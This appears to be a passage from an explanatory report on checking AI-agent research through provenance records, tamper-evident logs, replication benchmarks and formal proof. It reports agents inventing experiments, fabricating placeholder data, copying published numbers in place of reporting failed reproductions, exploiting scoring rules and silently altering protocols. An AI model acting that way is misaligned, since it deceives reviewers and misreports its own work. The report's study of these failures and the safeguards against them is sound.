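The agreement score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree, and it rose as models became more capable. The mistakes of the best AI reviewers may therefore overlap the most. A panel of strong models can still beat a panel of weak ones because each model makes fewer mistakes, but adding a second strong model helps less than expected from its accuracy.

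Shared errors also distort one model's grading of another. If both make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models that are less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with known answers, the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. The favouritism extended beyond a model's own family. Across nine judges, Goel and colleagues found that models received higher marks when their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after allowing for accuracy.

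In AI-run venues, an agent's paper may therefore get an easier review from a referee that reasons like its author. Using a different model as the referee removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves part of the problem. King and Worthington's judge came from a different company than their reviewer but may still share some of its errors, so the verdicts of their human editors matter more than the judge's.

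### How far mixing model families helps

MoltJournal, the agent-run preprint server, draws its review panels from different model families where it can. This is sensible and takes little effort, but the gain is probably modest. In Kim and colleagues' first dataset, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. In the second dataset, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a basic architecture about 8, so mixing helped more there. If mixing families lowered *r* from 0.6 to 0.5, three referees would count as 1.5 independent referees instead of 1.4.

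A venue can measure how much its panel gains from having more than one referee by planting errors in papers and recording which referees miss which ones. Suppose two referees each miss 40% of the errors. If they miss them independently, both will miss 16%. If their misses correlate at 0.5, both will miss 28%. The organisers can then choose the pair with the fewest joint misses, which might include a weaker model that catches different errors. They should also run the referees on the unaltered papers.

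Giving referees different evidence is likely to reduce shared errors more than giving the same evidence to different models. A referee that runs the code and one that reads the argument are prone to different errors. Referees that see only the manuscript all lack the information it omits, even if different companies trained them.

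## Provenance: the record of how a result was produced

A referee who reads the code and result files learns much more than one who reads only the manuscript, but some faults can't be seen in those files either. Finding them requires *provenance*, the record of who or what produced a result and which plan, data, code and runs it came from.

*What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) makes the case with two studies that leave identical files. Suppose two agents each train a program to detect a disease in scans from one hospital, and neither agent's files include a test on scans from a second hospital. The first agent's approved plan required that test, while the second agent's plan made it optional. A referee with only the files has no basis for treating the two studies differently, so it will accept both equally often, even if its verdicts are partly random. A more capable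 referee would have the same problem.

The plan matters even though both folders contain the same evidence, because only a reader who has seen the plan can tell that a required test is missing. The agent may have run out of time, or it may have run the test, got a bad result and left it out. Suppose that required tests go missing in 5% of studies whose claim is true and in 30% of studies whose claim is false. A reader who was 50% confident in the claim should drop to 14% on learning that a required test is missing.

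### What judges missed without the plan

Waks and Glocker made eight small study packages and a faulty copy of each. They showed the packages one at a time to 18 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model could report a defect, call the package clean or abstain. The models did not receive the approved plans, but some packages kept parts of the approval record.

| Fault in the package | Judges that reported a defect (of 18) |
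|---|---|
| Settings do not match the approved version | 18 |
| Compared methods had unequal budgets | 17 |
| Broad claim rests on internal data only | 17 |
| List of files for rebuilding the study is incomplete | 17 |
| Executed runs differ from the approved ones | 16 |
| Result file does not match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
| No statement of how the data were split | 2 |
| Required result file is missing | 1 |

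The first six faults left visible signs in the package, mostly contradictions, and nearly every judge noticed them. The last two were omissions, which a judge can recognise only by knowing what should have been there.

The judges also reported a defect in only one of 144 judgements of clean packages. The referees at the Journal of Agent Research did far worse, objecting to corrected drafts almost as often as to flawed ones. But the 288 judgements came from repeatedly judging just eight pairs, which Waks and Glocker wrote themselves, so the rates may not hold for real submissions.

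The judges scored low on missing items partly because the prompt told them to abstain when a package held too little information, and not to treat absence of evidence as evidence of a defect. No judge called any faulty package clean. A simple program that had the approved plans caught all eight faults without a false alarm, but it also had the specific rule for each fault. The comparison therefore can't show whether the program did better because it had the plans, because it had the rules, or because fixed checks suit this task. Waks and Glocker propose a test that gives the judges and the program the same information, but they have not yet run it.

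A venue that used such judges would need a rule for papers on which they abstain. If it accepted those papers, it would let through most studies with missing items. If it held them back, it would also delay many honest studies, since the judges abstained in 44% of their judgements of clean packages.

### A plan and a list of runs

Before running anything, an agent comparing a new training method with an old one might write down the question, the data, the methods, the measure of success and the rule for deciding which method won. Waks and Glocker call the approved version of this plan a *study contract*. The contract also lists the expected runs, the evidence each claim needs, and the people who approved it.

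The contract sets rules for how the agent may adapt instead of fixing every step, because a fixed plan would stop it from responding to what it finds, which is much of the reason for using an agent. The contract might allow the agent to vary certain settings, or to stop a search early under a stated condition. To go beyond these rules, the agent must either get a new approval or label the work as exploratory and make a weaker claim.

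Writing those rules takes some knowledge of the subject. Moving files to another folder is harmless in almost any study. Changing the batch size, the number of examples a model processes at once, can alter training even though it looks like similar housekeeping, so the contract has to state whether such a change is allowed.

The list of expected runs prevents missing runs from improving a study's results unnoticed. Suppose the plan calls for twelve runs of each method, and four runs of the new method crash. The eight that finish average 80% accuracy, against 78% for the old method. If the crashed runs would have scored 60%, the new method's true average is 73%, which is worse than the old method's. The 20 remaining results may look perfectly consistent to a referee, who needs the list to see that four are missing and that all four belong to the new method.

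The plan should state in advance how the analysis will treat missing runs. Waks and Glocker do not require dividing every average by the planned number of runs, because some crashes have nothing to do with the method. A crashed run can be restarted if the record shows one expected run with several attempts rather than a new run that succeeded.

### Why failed attempts have to count

Lost runs can bias a single comparison. Agents can do more damage by repeating whole comparisons, because another attempt costs them very little. If a test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect, the chance of at least one false success in *n* independent attempts is

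1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 attempts this comes to 64%. The table shows what happens to a reader who sees only the success. It assumes that the test detects a real effect 80% of the time and the reader starts out 20% confident that the effect exists.

| Attempts made | Chance of at least one false success | Justified confidence after one reported success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 28% |
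| 100 | 99% | 20% |

The paper looks the same in every row of the table. After a hundred attempts, a reported success is almost no evidence for the claim, because the agent would almost certainly have had a success to report whether or not the claim was true. Attempts that reuse the same data are not fully independent, so in practice the chance of a false success still rises with more attempts, but more slowly than the table shows.

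A reader who knows the number of attempts can correct for it. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, so each attempt must pass at 0.25%. The chance of at least one false success across the 20 attempts then falls back to 4.9%. With a full record, the reader can also look at the failures. One success in 20 tries at detecting the same effect is what one would expect if there were no effect.

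Failed attempts can disappear from the record without anyone being dishonest. An agent that tries a method, sees it fail, adjusts it and tries again is doing ordinary research. The problem arises when the manuscript describes only the last version.

### Hashes and logs

A plan is useful as evidence only if readers can tell that nobody rewrote it after seeing the results. The usual tool is a *hash*, a short string that a standard program computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, and there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same one. To link a series of records, the program includes the previous hash in each new calculation:

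hash of record *n* = H(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. The first record might be the plan, followed by the code, the data, the raw output and the tables in the paper. If someone edits the plan afterwards, its hash changes, and so does every later hash.

Anyone who controls all the files can recompute the whole chain, so the agent also has to deposit the plan's hash with the venue or another outsider before the first run. The chain must include the program that ran, because, as Waks and Glocker point out, printing a plan's hash in a report proves little if the computer executed something else. In their system, approval covers both the plan and the version of the software that turns it into instructions for each run, and changing either one cancels the approval.

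A hash chain can reveal whether log entries were changed after they were written, but not whether they were true in the first place. If the agent writes its own log, it can record false entries that still pass the hash check. The machine that runs the experiments should therefore write the log, in a place where the agent cannot edit it.

Waks and Glocker treat an agent's own account of its work as untrusted, including its report that it has finished. This caution is justified, because Jr. AI Scientist's writing agent invented experiments even though its developers had forbidden this.

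An agent can also mislead by omission, the kind of fault that the 18 judges mostly missed. If a data file is missing and the agent silently skips the analysis that needed it, the manuscript contains no contradiction for a referee to find. A machine-written log would contain the error message whether or not the agent reported it.

AI-run venues could go further and run the registered experiments on their own computers. Most of the work that agents submit is computational, so this is far easier than it would be for a chemistry journal. But an agent could still make 20 attempts in private, register the one that worked and have the venue rerun it. If the rerun uses the same data and the same *seed* (the number that fixes a program's random choices), it will reproduce the lucky result exactly. The venue can reduce this problem by choosing new seeds after registration. A success that came purely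 from a lucky seed would then recur only about 5% of the time. Exposing a result that came from a lucky choice of data would require new data.

### From each claim to its evidence and a person

Even a complete log is hard to use if readers can't find the part that supports a particular sentence. Ma proposes adding a *blueprint* to each paper, a graph whose nodes are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions. Links show which nodes support, expand or contradict each other. The idea comes from a tool mathematicians use to break a long theorem into small pieces that different people can verify separately. Outside mathematics the pieces don't form a proof, but a referee could check one link without reconstructing the whole argument.

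Making a blueprint takes effort and judgement, as Ma acknowledges, but the author has to do it only once. Agents could presumably draft the graph easily, but a wrong link takes no more effort to write than a right one, so somebody still has to check the graph.

The agent society's ledger tied reported numbers to output files, but many of the society's errors were misinterpretations of those numbers in the text. Waks and Glocker's contracts deal with some of these errors by limiting the scope of each claim in advance. If a study lacks the required test at a second hospital, the system can allow a claim about the original data and block one about hospitals in general.

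Finally, the record names a person who approved the plan, any exceptions to it and the release of the report. Waks and Glocker require that person to confirm their identity through a channel the agent does not control, so a "yes" in a chat window is not enough. Their prototype is unfinished. In one audit, it refused 11 of 14 unauthorised actions but did not pass overall, because the audit never reached the other three.

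A named approver gives readers someone to hold responsible, which they cannot get from an agent. The name is weaker evidence that anyone read the plan carefully, since someone who approves a hundred plans a day is probably approving them without reading them.

### A record that agents kept themselves

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) give a worked example in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*. Their agents, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, studied a fast method for reconstructing maps of sea-surface temperature. The agents stored tasks, reviews and decisions as plain text files, with discussion threads where they could add comments but not change old ones.

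The agents also tested whether the method could forecast temperatures. Before the test, they recorded a rule that the method had to beat three simple forecasts by a statistically significant margin. The first repeated the latest value, the second used the long-run average for the season, and the third used a standard formula that predicts each value from the previous one. The method did not meet the rule at any of the four forecast lengths, and the paper reports the hypothesis as refuted.

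The rule greatly affected what the paper could claim. At one month ahead, the method's squared error was 88% lower than that of the seasonal average. An agent without a rule could truthfully have put that figure in the abstract. But repeating the latest value and using the standard formula both did slightly better than the new method.

A script then checked 77 numerical claims in the report against the saved result files and reproduced all of them. The record also lists four human interventions, which help a reader judge what "autonomous" means here: the initial brief, an instruction to start again with real data after a first round used only synthetic data, a clarification of the page limit, and comments on a draft. The last two were minor, but the instruction to use real data was a scientific decision, and arguably the most important one in the project.

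The agents wrote the rule, ran the test and kept the files, so an outsider has to trust that the rule came first. There is some reason to trust that here, because an agent that rewrote its rule to suit the results would be unlikely to choose one that its method failed. If the forecast had succeeded, the same files would have been much less convincing without a hash of the rule stored elsewhere before the test.

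### How rarely such records exist

Most AI research systems publish far less than this. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) read the papers behind 24 working systems for *Autonomous Research Agents* and noted what each had made public.

| Made public | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the team selected the results it reported | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or logs of the runs | 9 (38%) |

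A reader who has the code but not the seeds or logs can see what a system is able to do, but can't establish what it did when it produced the paper. The figure for selection is better than one might fear, but for a third of the systems, readers still can't tell which row of the table of attempts applies.

These percentages are approximate. One person did the main coding. When a second person coded ten of the systems from their abstracts, the two agreed 90% of the time on released materials but only 60% on whether a system had disclosed its selection of results. Ding and colleagues did not try to rerun the published code, so the code may not work for some of the 83%.

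The survey covers systems, but a venue could quickly raise the share of its own papers that come with logs by refusing submissions without them. Keeping a record this detailed is a burden for a human laboratory, but an agent's actions already pass through a computer, so saving them mostly requires storage and a decision to do it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Provenance also helps establish who deserves credit and whether two findings are independent. Both questions arose in September 2026, when Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) a discovery its agents had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

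Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and found over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents chose 3,500 systems for a closer look and wrote reports on 20 of those. One system, in viruses that infect bacteria, combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats are copied into short RNA molecules during infection. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

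Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his unpublished work already described the same patterns. He had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. He thinks prior knowledge and human direction more likely played a larger part than the word "autonomous" suggests.

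Anthropic says that it contributed only the initial prompt to the search, and that its scientists did the laboratory work afterwards. It also says that Claude appears to have been the first to notice the repeats and the enzyme's partner. Recul notes that the company did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Outside scientists also disagreed about how much the agents had contributed. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought the agents had worked from a broad direction and used their own judgement about what mattered in the data. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

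Dated copies of Mestre's drafts could establish what he had found and when. An outside auditor with access to the list of training data could check whether his files, or anything derived from them, had reached the model. The full prompts and agent logs would show how much the scientists had steered the search, and a list of any earlier searches would show whether other attempts had failed first. For now, readers have only one person's account of unpublished work and a company's account of its own search. These could both be accurate, because two groups can find the same thing in similar data.

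The two findings also support each other less if they are not independent. Suppose each report, taken alone, would be five times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. A reader who starts at 20% should reach 56% after one report and 86% after two independent ones. If the second derives entirely from the first, the reader should stay at 56%. Agents make independence harder to judge, because a model may have absorbed an idea from its training data without any citation or memory of the source.

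The dispute has little effect on whether the repeats exist, since other biologists can look for them in the viral DNA, whoever noticed them first. It matters much more for the claim that an AI made the discovery with little human help, which an outsider cannot check without a record of the process. Readers faced the same difficulty with every paper at Agents4Science, where authors had to state how much of the work their AI had done.

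### An intact record of a bad result

An experiment can be invalid even if its record is complete and accurate. Jr. AI Scientist's image-sorting methods scored well because the standard test revealed which group each batch of images came from. An agent could register that test in advance, complete every run, hash every file and obtain a person's approval, and the result would still be wrong. One submission to the Journal of Agent Research used a script that replaced failed attempts with correct answers. A hash of the output file would prove only that nobody had altered it after the script made those replacements.

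Waks and Glocker say that their contracts test whether a study followed its plan, not whether its conclusion is true. They also expect agents to exploit contracts if rewarded for satisfying them. An agent could build a perfect record of trivial claims by proposing narrow, easy studies that always meet their own requirements. A venue would have to judge whether the plan was worth carrying out, as well as whether the agent carried it out.

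A good record prevents an unsound paper from looking sound through hidden failures, missing tests or rules written after the results. How much this raises a venue's likelihood ratio depends on how many of its unsound papers rely on those methods, and nobody has measured that. Someone also has to use the record. Chen and colleagues' four-page paper came out of 74 agent sessions, more than most referees would care to read. Programs can count the runs, compare the hashes and match the numbers to their files, but working out whether the experiment measured the right thing takes a referee who understands the subject, or a new experiment that measures it differently.

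## Replication: rerunning and repeating the work

A reader can see from a complete record what an agent did, but not whether repeating the work would produce the same result. There are several ways to repeat a study, and they catch different errors.

### Four ways to repeat a study

*Reproduction* means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. *Reanalysis* keeps the data but lets other analysts make their own reasonable choices, such as which outliers to drop. *Independent reimplementation* means writing new code from the paper's description. *Replication on new data* tests the same claim with evidence the original study did not use. People often call independent reimplementation replication too, since it tests the claim without relying on the original code.

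| Way of repeating the study | Errors it can expose | Errors it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Bugs, leaked test data, fake input data |
| Reanalysis | Results that depend on one choice of analysis | Bad data, a flawed design |
| Independent reimplementation | Bugs, steps that the paper omits or misdescribes | Bad data, flaws in the method as described |
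| Replication on new data | Chance findings, effects peculiar to one dataset | Flawed measurements that the new study copies |

A rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. If test questions leaked into a model's training data, the rerun will produce the same inflated score. A rerun can also miss fake data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses of AI research systems in which agents whose experiments had failed generated placeholder data and reported results as if the analysis had worked. If the agent saves the placeholder file with its code, a rerun will reproduce those results.

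New data would expose most leaks, and they also showed how far Station's agents had overstated one of their gains. But new data don't help if the second study measures the wrong thing in the same way. If another laboratory had repeated a maze experiment without the sand Young used to quiet the floor, its rats could also have found their way by sound, and the two studies would have agreed.

### What human researchers found

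In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its repeats of 100 psychology studies. The repeats matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). A later project repeated 50 cancer-biology experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results replicated.

The largest effort so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its 865 researchers drew on 3,900 social-science papers published from 2009 to 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the main results, published in April 2026.

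| Test | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Reanalysis by at least five analysts per paper | 100 | 74% of analyses reached the original conclusion, 34% came close to the original effect size |
| Replication on new data | 164 | 49% found a statistically significant effect with the original pattern |

Whether a paper reproduced depended heavily on what its authors had shared. When they had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers that SCORE checked. An AI-run venue can require data and code from everyone, so 91% is the fairer figure to compare it with.

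*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from the 164 papers. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Some of the failed replications may have tested real effects that the original papers exaggerated, so the failures don't show that half of the original claims were false. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, but many real effects are probably smaller than that. For a simple correlation, a study with about 330 participants has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, but only a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10.

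The success rate also depends on how one defines success. Across 13 measures, it ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A venue therefore has to choose its measure before it sees the results; otherwise it could pick whichever makes its papers look best.

SCORE also found that its different measures of credibility were only weakly related to each other, so a successful rerun is a poor substitute for new data. There is no reliable automated substitute yet either. Two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted which findings would replicate with 76% and 78% accuracy, but none of three automated methods was consistently effective. SCORE began in 2019, so current models might do better.

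### How well agents rerun existing code

Agents have become very good at reproducing a paper's results from its code and data. CORE-Bench tests this with tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. In 2024 the best agent got 19% of the hardest tasks right. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and several others had scored 97.4%.

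The corrections were necessary because 15 of the original tasks had errors and 20 had shortcuts, such as output files that already contained the answer. Even in the corrected version, one agent found its data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one. It failed the task because it chose a number from the wrong experiment, but the right number would have looked like a successful reproduction.

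*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the published answer influences an agent. Its benchmark has 221 tasks from 54 papers. For all but ten impossible tasks, people had already run the code three times and got identical results.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
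| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, without the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The impossible tasks lacked the data or code needed to run them. When the agents had only the files, both recognised this every time. When they could also read the paper, they tended to take the expected number from it instead of reporting that the reproduction had failed. A venue should therefore hide the reported results from the agent that runs the code, and use a separate program to compare the numbers afterwards.

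Judging a whole paper is harder than recovering one number. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) asks agents to rate the reproducibility of 112 social-science papers on a four-point scale. The best existing agent chose the right rating 21.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and an agent designed for the benchmark reached 36.6%. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, March 2026) raised this to 44.6%, at $1.93 per paper. Its system ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the score is weak evidence of what current models could do.

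The system mistakenly gave the lowest rating to 32 papers whose main findings people had reproduced. In 14 of those cases it had failed to set up the software, and in seven it had planned the work badly, for example by running scripts in the wrong order. A venue that treated every failed rerun as a fault in the paper would penalize authors for the agent's errors.

Using agents to reproduce results saves a lot of human labour. One reproduction project in economics and political science needed 347 researchers for 110 papers. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people working alone took 2.11 times as long to reproduce a result as people working with an agent. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions without human help beyond the initial setup.

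### Rebuilding a study from the paper

Agents are much weaker when they have to write the code themselves. PaperBench tests this on machine-learning papers, giving partial credit for each component that works. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent scored 27%, against 41% for human experts on the same subset. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) gives newer scores and a cost of about $832 for one full evaluation, which covers 20 papers.

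*ReplicationBench* (2025) covers astrophysics, and *PRBench* (2026) covers computational results from 30 physics papers. The most recent test, *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), has 93 tasks in 12 research areas.

| Benchmark | Date of result | Best agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Early 2025 | 27% |
| ReplicationBench | October 2025 | Under 20% |
| PRBench | March 2026 | 34% |
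| PaperBench | April 2026 | 33.7% |
| PaperBenchX | October 2026 | 59.1% |

The benchmarks differ in difficulty and grading, so the table doesn't measure progress from one row to the next. Partial credit also makes the agents look more successful than they are. On PaperBenchX, the best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced only 14% of the 93 tasks, and 71 tasks were not fully reproduced by any of the ten agents tested. Wu and colleagues found that agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the results.

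A replication attempt can also finish without testing the original claim. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes an auditing system that ran 93% of 30 reproduction tasks robustly. The most common faults it found were incomplete execution (53.3%) and silent changes to the experimental protocol (20.0%). A program that checks only whether the code finished without an error would miss both.

Replicators have their own ways to cheat. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) forbids its agents to adjust results towards the original paper's values, weaken the method used for comparison, or choose a stopping point after seeing the outcome. Like authors, replicators can also hide failed attempts, so a venue needs logs from both.

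Even an honest replication can be hard to interpret. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to repeat a study of whether GPT-6 Astra could work directly with the weights of small neural networks, the numbers that determine what the networks do. Astra had identified the language a network was trained on in all six attempts. Opus answered "English" every time and was right in five of 15. Opus recognised a network trained to flatter its users in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its own.

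But Opus also had the flattering network's vocabulary, and the original paper does not say whether Astra did. The difference might come from the models or from the materials they received. If the original claim was only about Astra, testing Opus could not have refuted it.

### ScientistTwo's integrity audit

The reruns of ScientistTwo's papers belonged to a wider integrity audit. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, had designed the audit for an earlier system from Google Cloud AI Research. It has four checks:

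- A program reruns the code and compares the scores with those in the paper.
- Language models look for code that breaks the task's rules, for instance by storing the answers to known test cases.
- A search of academic databases looks for references that do not exist.
- Language models compare the paper's description of its method with the code.

Meng and colleagues also applied these checks to four systems built by others. Depending on the system, the scores held up in as few as 42% of papers, and as many as 21% of references were fabricated. ScientistTwo did far better, especially after its developers added agents to correct faults before the audit.

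| Audit of ScientistTwo | Without correcting agents | Finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores returned | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Papers whose code broke the rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| Fabricated references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers whose method matched the code | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

Nam and colleagues carried out this audit on their own system, and four of the seven also worked on ScientistOne. The audit covered 49 of the 86 papers that ScientistTwo produced. The correcting agents target three of the four checks, which is sensible quality control but makes the perfect results less informative. If the auditing models tend to overlook the same mismatches as the correcting agents, those mismatches will go undetected.

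In the version without correcting agents, all 50 papers passed the rerun, including the one whose code exploited the scoring rules, because rerunning that code reproduced the illegitimate score exactly. The other four checks are useful because a rerun can miss this kind of problem, but they compare a paper only with its own files, its task or the published literature. None tests whether the method works on data ScientistTwo did not use.

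### What one replication is worth

Suppose a replication succeeds for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A successful replication then has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. A reader who starts out 20% confident has odds of 0.25, and a success raises these to 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. Acceptance by a venue with a ratio of 3 would raise the same reader's confidence to only 43%.

These figures assume that the replicator is competent and cannot copy the answer. The table shows how they change when either assumption fails, again for a reader who starts at 20%.

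| Replicator | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Often can't get the experiment to work | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| Often copies the reported result | 90% | 37% | 38% | 4% |

The second replicator's successes are still good evidence, because a false claim rarely passes by accident, but its failures are much weaker evidence. Agents that rebuild experiments from papers currently resemble this second replicator, so a venue should send claims that fail to another replicator before rejecting them. The 37% for the copying replicator is taken from the rate at which Claude Code failed to recognize impossible tasks when it had the paper.

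A replicator that runs on the same model as the author may repeat the author's errors. Jr. AI Scientist repeatedly wrote image-sorting methods that exploited the way the test grouped its images. A second copy of the agent, rebuilding one of these methods from its description, might well make the same mistake and confirm the result.

Suppose that a fifth of a venue's false claims come from errors that the replicator would repeat, and that these claims pass as often as true ones. The share of all false claims that pass is then

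0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%

The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 4, and a successful replication raises the reader's confidence in the claim from 20% to 51% instead of 82%. If half of the false claims come from shared errors, it raises that confidence only to 32%. Using a model from another company helps only partly. New data and a different measure of the effect are safer, because a shared coding habit is then less likely to produce the same wrong answer.

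### Auditing a venue by random sample

No venue has to replicate every paper to learn how reliable its papers are on average. Let *f* be the share of its papers that would fail a replication. The chance that 30 randomly chosen papers all pass is

(1 − *f*)³⁰

This equals 5% when *f* is 9.5%. At any higher failure rate, all 30 papers would pass less than one time in 20, so the venue can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 10%. For other sample sizes with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of papers.

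| Papers audited, all passing | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The bound barely depends on the size of the venue, so 30 audits limit the possible failure rate among 10,000 papers almost as tightly as among 1,000. The bound rises as more of the audited papers fail, to 15% with one failure in 30 and 24% with three.

A perfect record is also a reason to check the replicator. The reliable replicator in the earlier example fails 10% of true claims, so even if all 30 of a venue's claims were true, they would all pass only 4% of the time. If that venue reported no failures on new data, its replicator would be either unusually good or too lenient. Perfect records are more believable for simple reruns, where the best agents now make few mistakes.

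The calculation works only if the venue chooses the papers at random. Authors who know which papers will be audited can be careful with only those. Editors may choose papers that look strong or cost little to repeat, and 30 successful replications of these would be no evidence about the others. The venue could prevent both problems by drawing the sample after accepting the papers, using a public random number that it does not control.

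A venue must then keep the difficult papers in the sample. SCORE initially selected papers at random, but whether a replication went ahead depended on resources and on finding willing experts. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started replicating 198 and finished 164. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the finished ones. If a venue draws 40 papers and completes 30 replications, all successful, it should also report that ten papers are unresolved, because if all ten would have failed, the sample's failure rate would be 25%.

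A small sample can miss fabrication by a single operator. If one operator supplies 5% of a venue's papers and fabricates all of them, a random sample of 30 papers has a 21% chance of including none of them. Continuing audits would make the fabrication harder to sustain. If a venue audits a tenth of its papers at random, it has an 88% chance of checking at least one of 20 fabricated papers.

### Where repetition stays slow and expensive

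Thirty reruns at PaperRepro's price would cost about $58. Repeating large experiments costs more because the replicator has to pay for the computing time again. ScientistTwo spends an average of $3,765 and about two and a half days on each paper, mostly on developing and testing ideas. A replicator can skip the failed ideas and repeat only the final experiments, which should take considerably less time and money.

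These low costs apply to work done entirely on a computer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that AI replication in theoretical and computational fields needs no extra physical resources. *ReplicationBench* uses astrophysics partly because the field relies on archived data and requires little new experimentation.

Anyone repeating a laboratory or field study has to wait for cells to grow, patients to recover or voters to answer a survey, and has to pay for the materials, equipment and participants again. If data collection takes twelve months and analysis takes two, an agent that does the analysis in a day shortens the project from fourteen months to just over twelve.

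Robotic laboratories can speed up some of this work, but somebody still has to establish what the robot made. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory reported to have synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how it had identified them. Repeating the synthesis in a second laboratory would not answer that objection if that laboratory identified the compounds the same way.

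In some fields, replicating a study with existing data is cheaper than collecting new data. Some SCORE teams collected new data and others used existing data that the original study had not used, with similar success rates. An agent could use census records, old surveys or telescope archives in the same way, after checking that the author's agent had not already used them. For a new drug or an unfamiliar chemical reaction, there may be no existing data, so someone would have to run the experiment.

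## Formal proof: results checked by a proof program

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so a referee can check it without repeating an experiment. But human referees can overlook a gap in a step that looks routine. A *formal proof* spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that a computer generally has to check them, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Software that does this is called a *proof assistant*, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

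### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a small example with the statement

*p* ∧ *q* → *q* ∧ *p*

This means that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *q* and *p* are both true. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume *p* ∧ *q*, and call this assumption *h*.
2. Split the goal, *q* ∧ *p*, into two smaller goals, *q* and *p*.
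3. Prove *q* with the right half of *h*.
4. Prove *p* with the left half of *h*.

If the author swapped the two halves of *h*, Lean would reject the proof, because the left half proves *p* where the goal is *q*.

For longer proofs, authors use programs that search for suitable steps, or have an AI agent write the whole proof. Lean converts the result into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each one by fixed rules. The search programs and the AI agent can make mistakes, but the check depends only on the kernel being correct.

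Authors can also cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, instead of proving them again. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how this lets many contributors split a large problem into pieces and combine the solutions, confident that each piece is correct.

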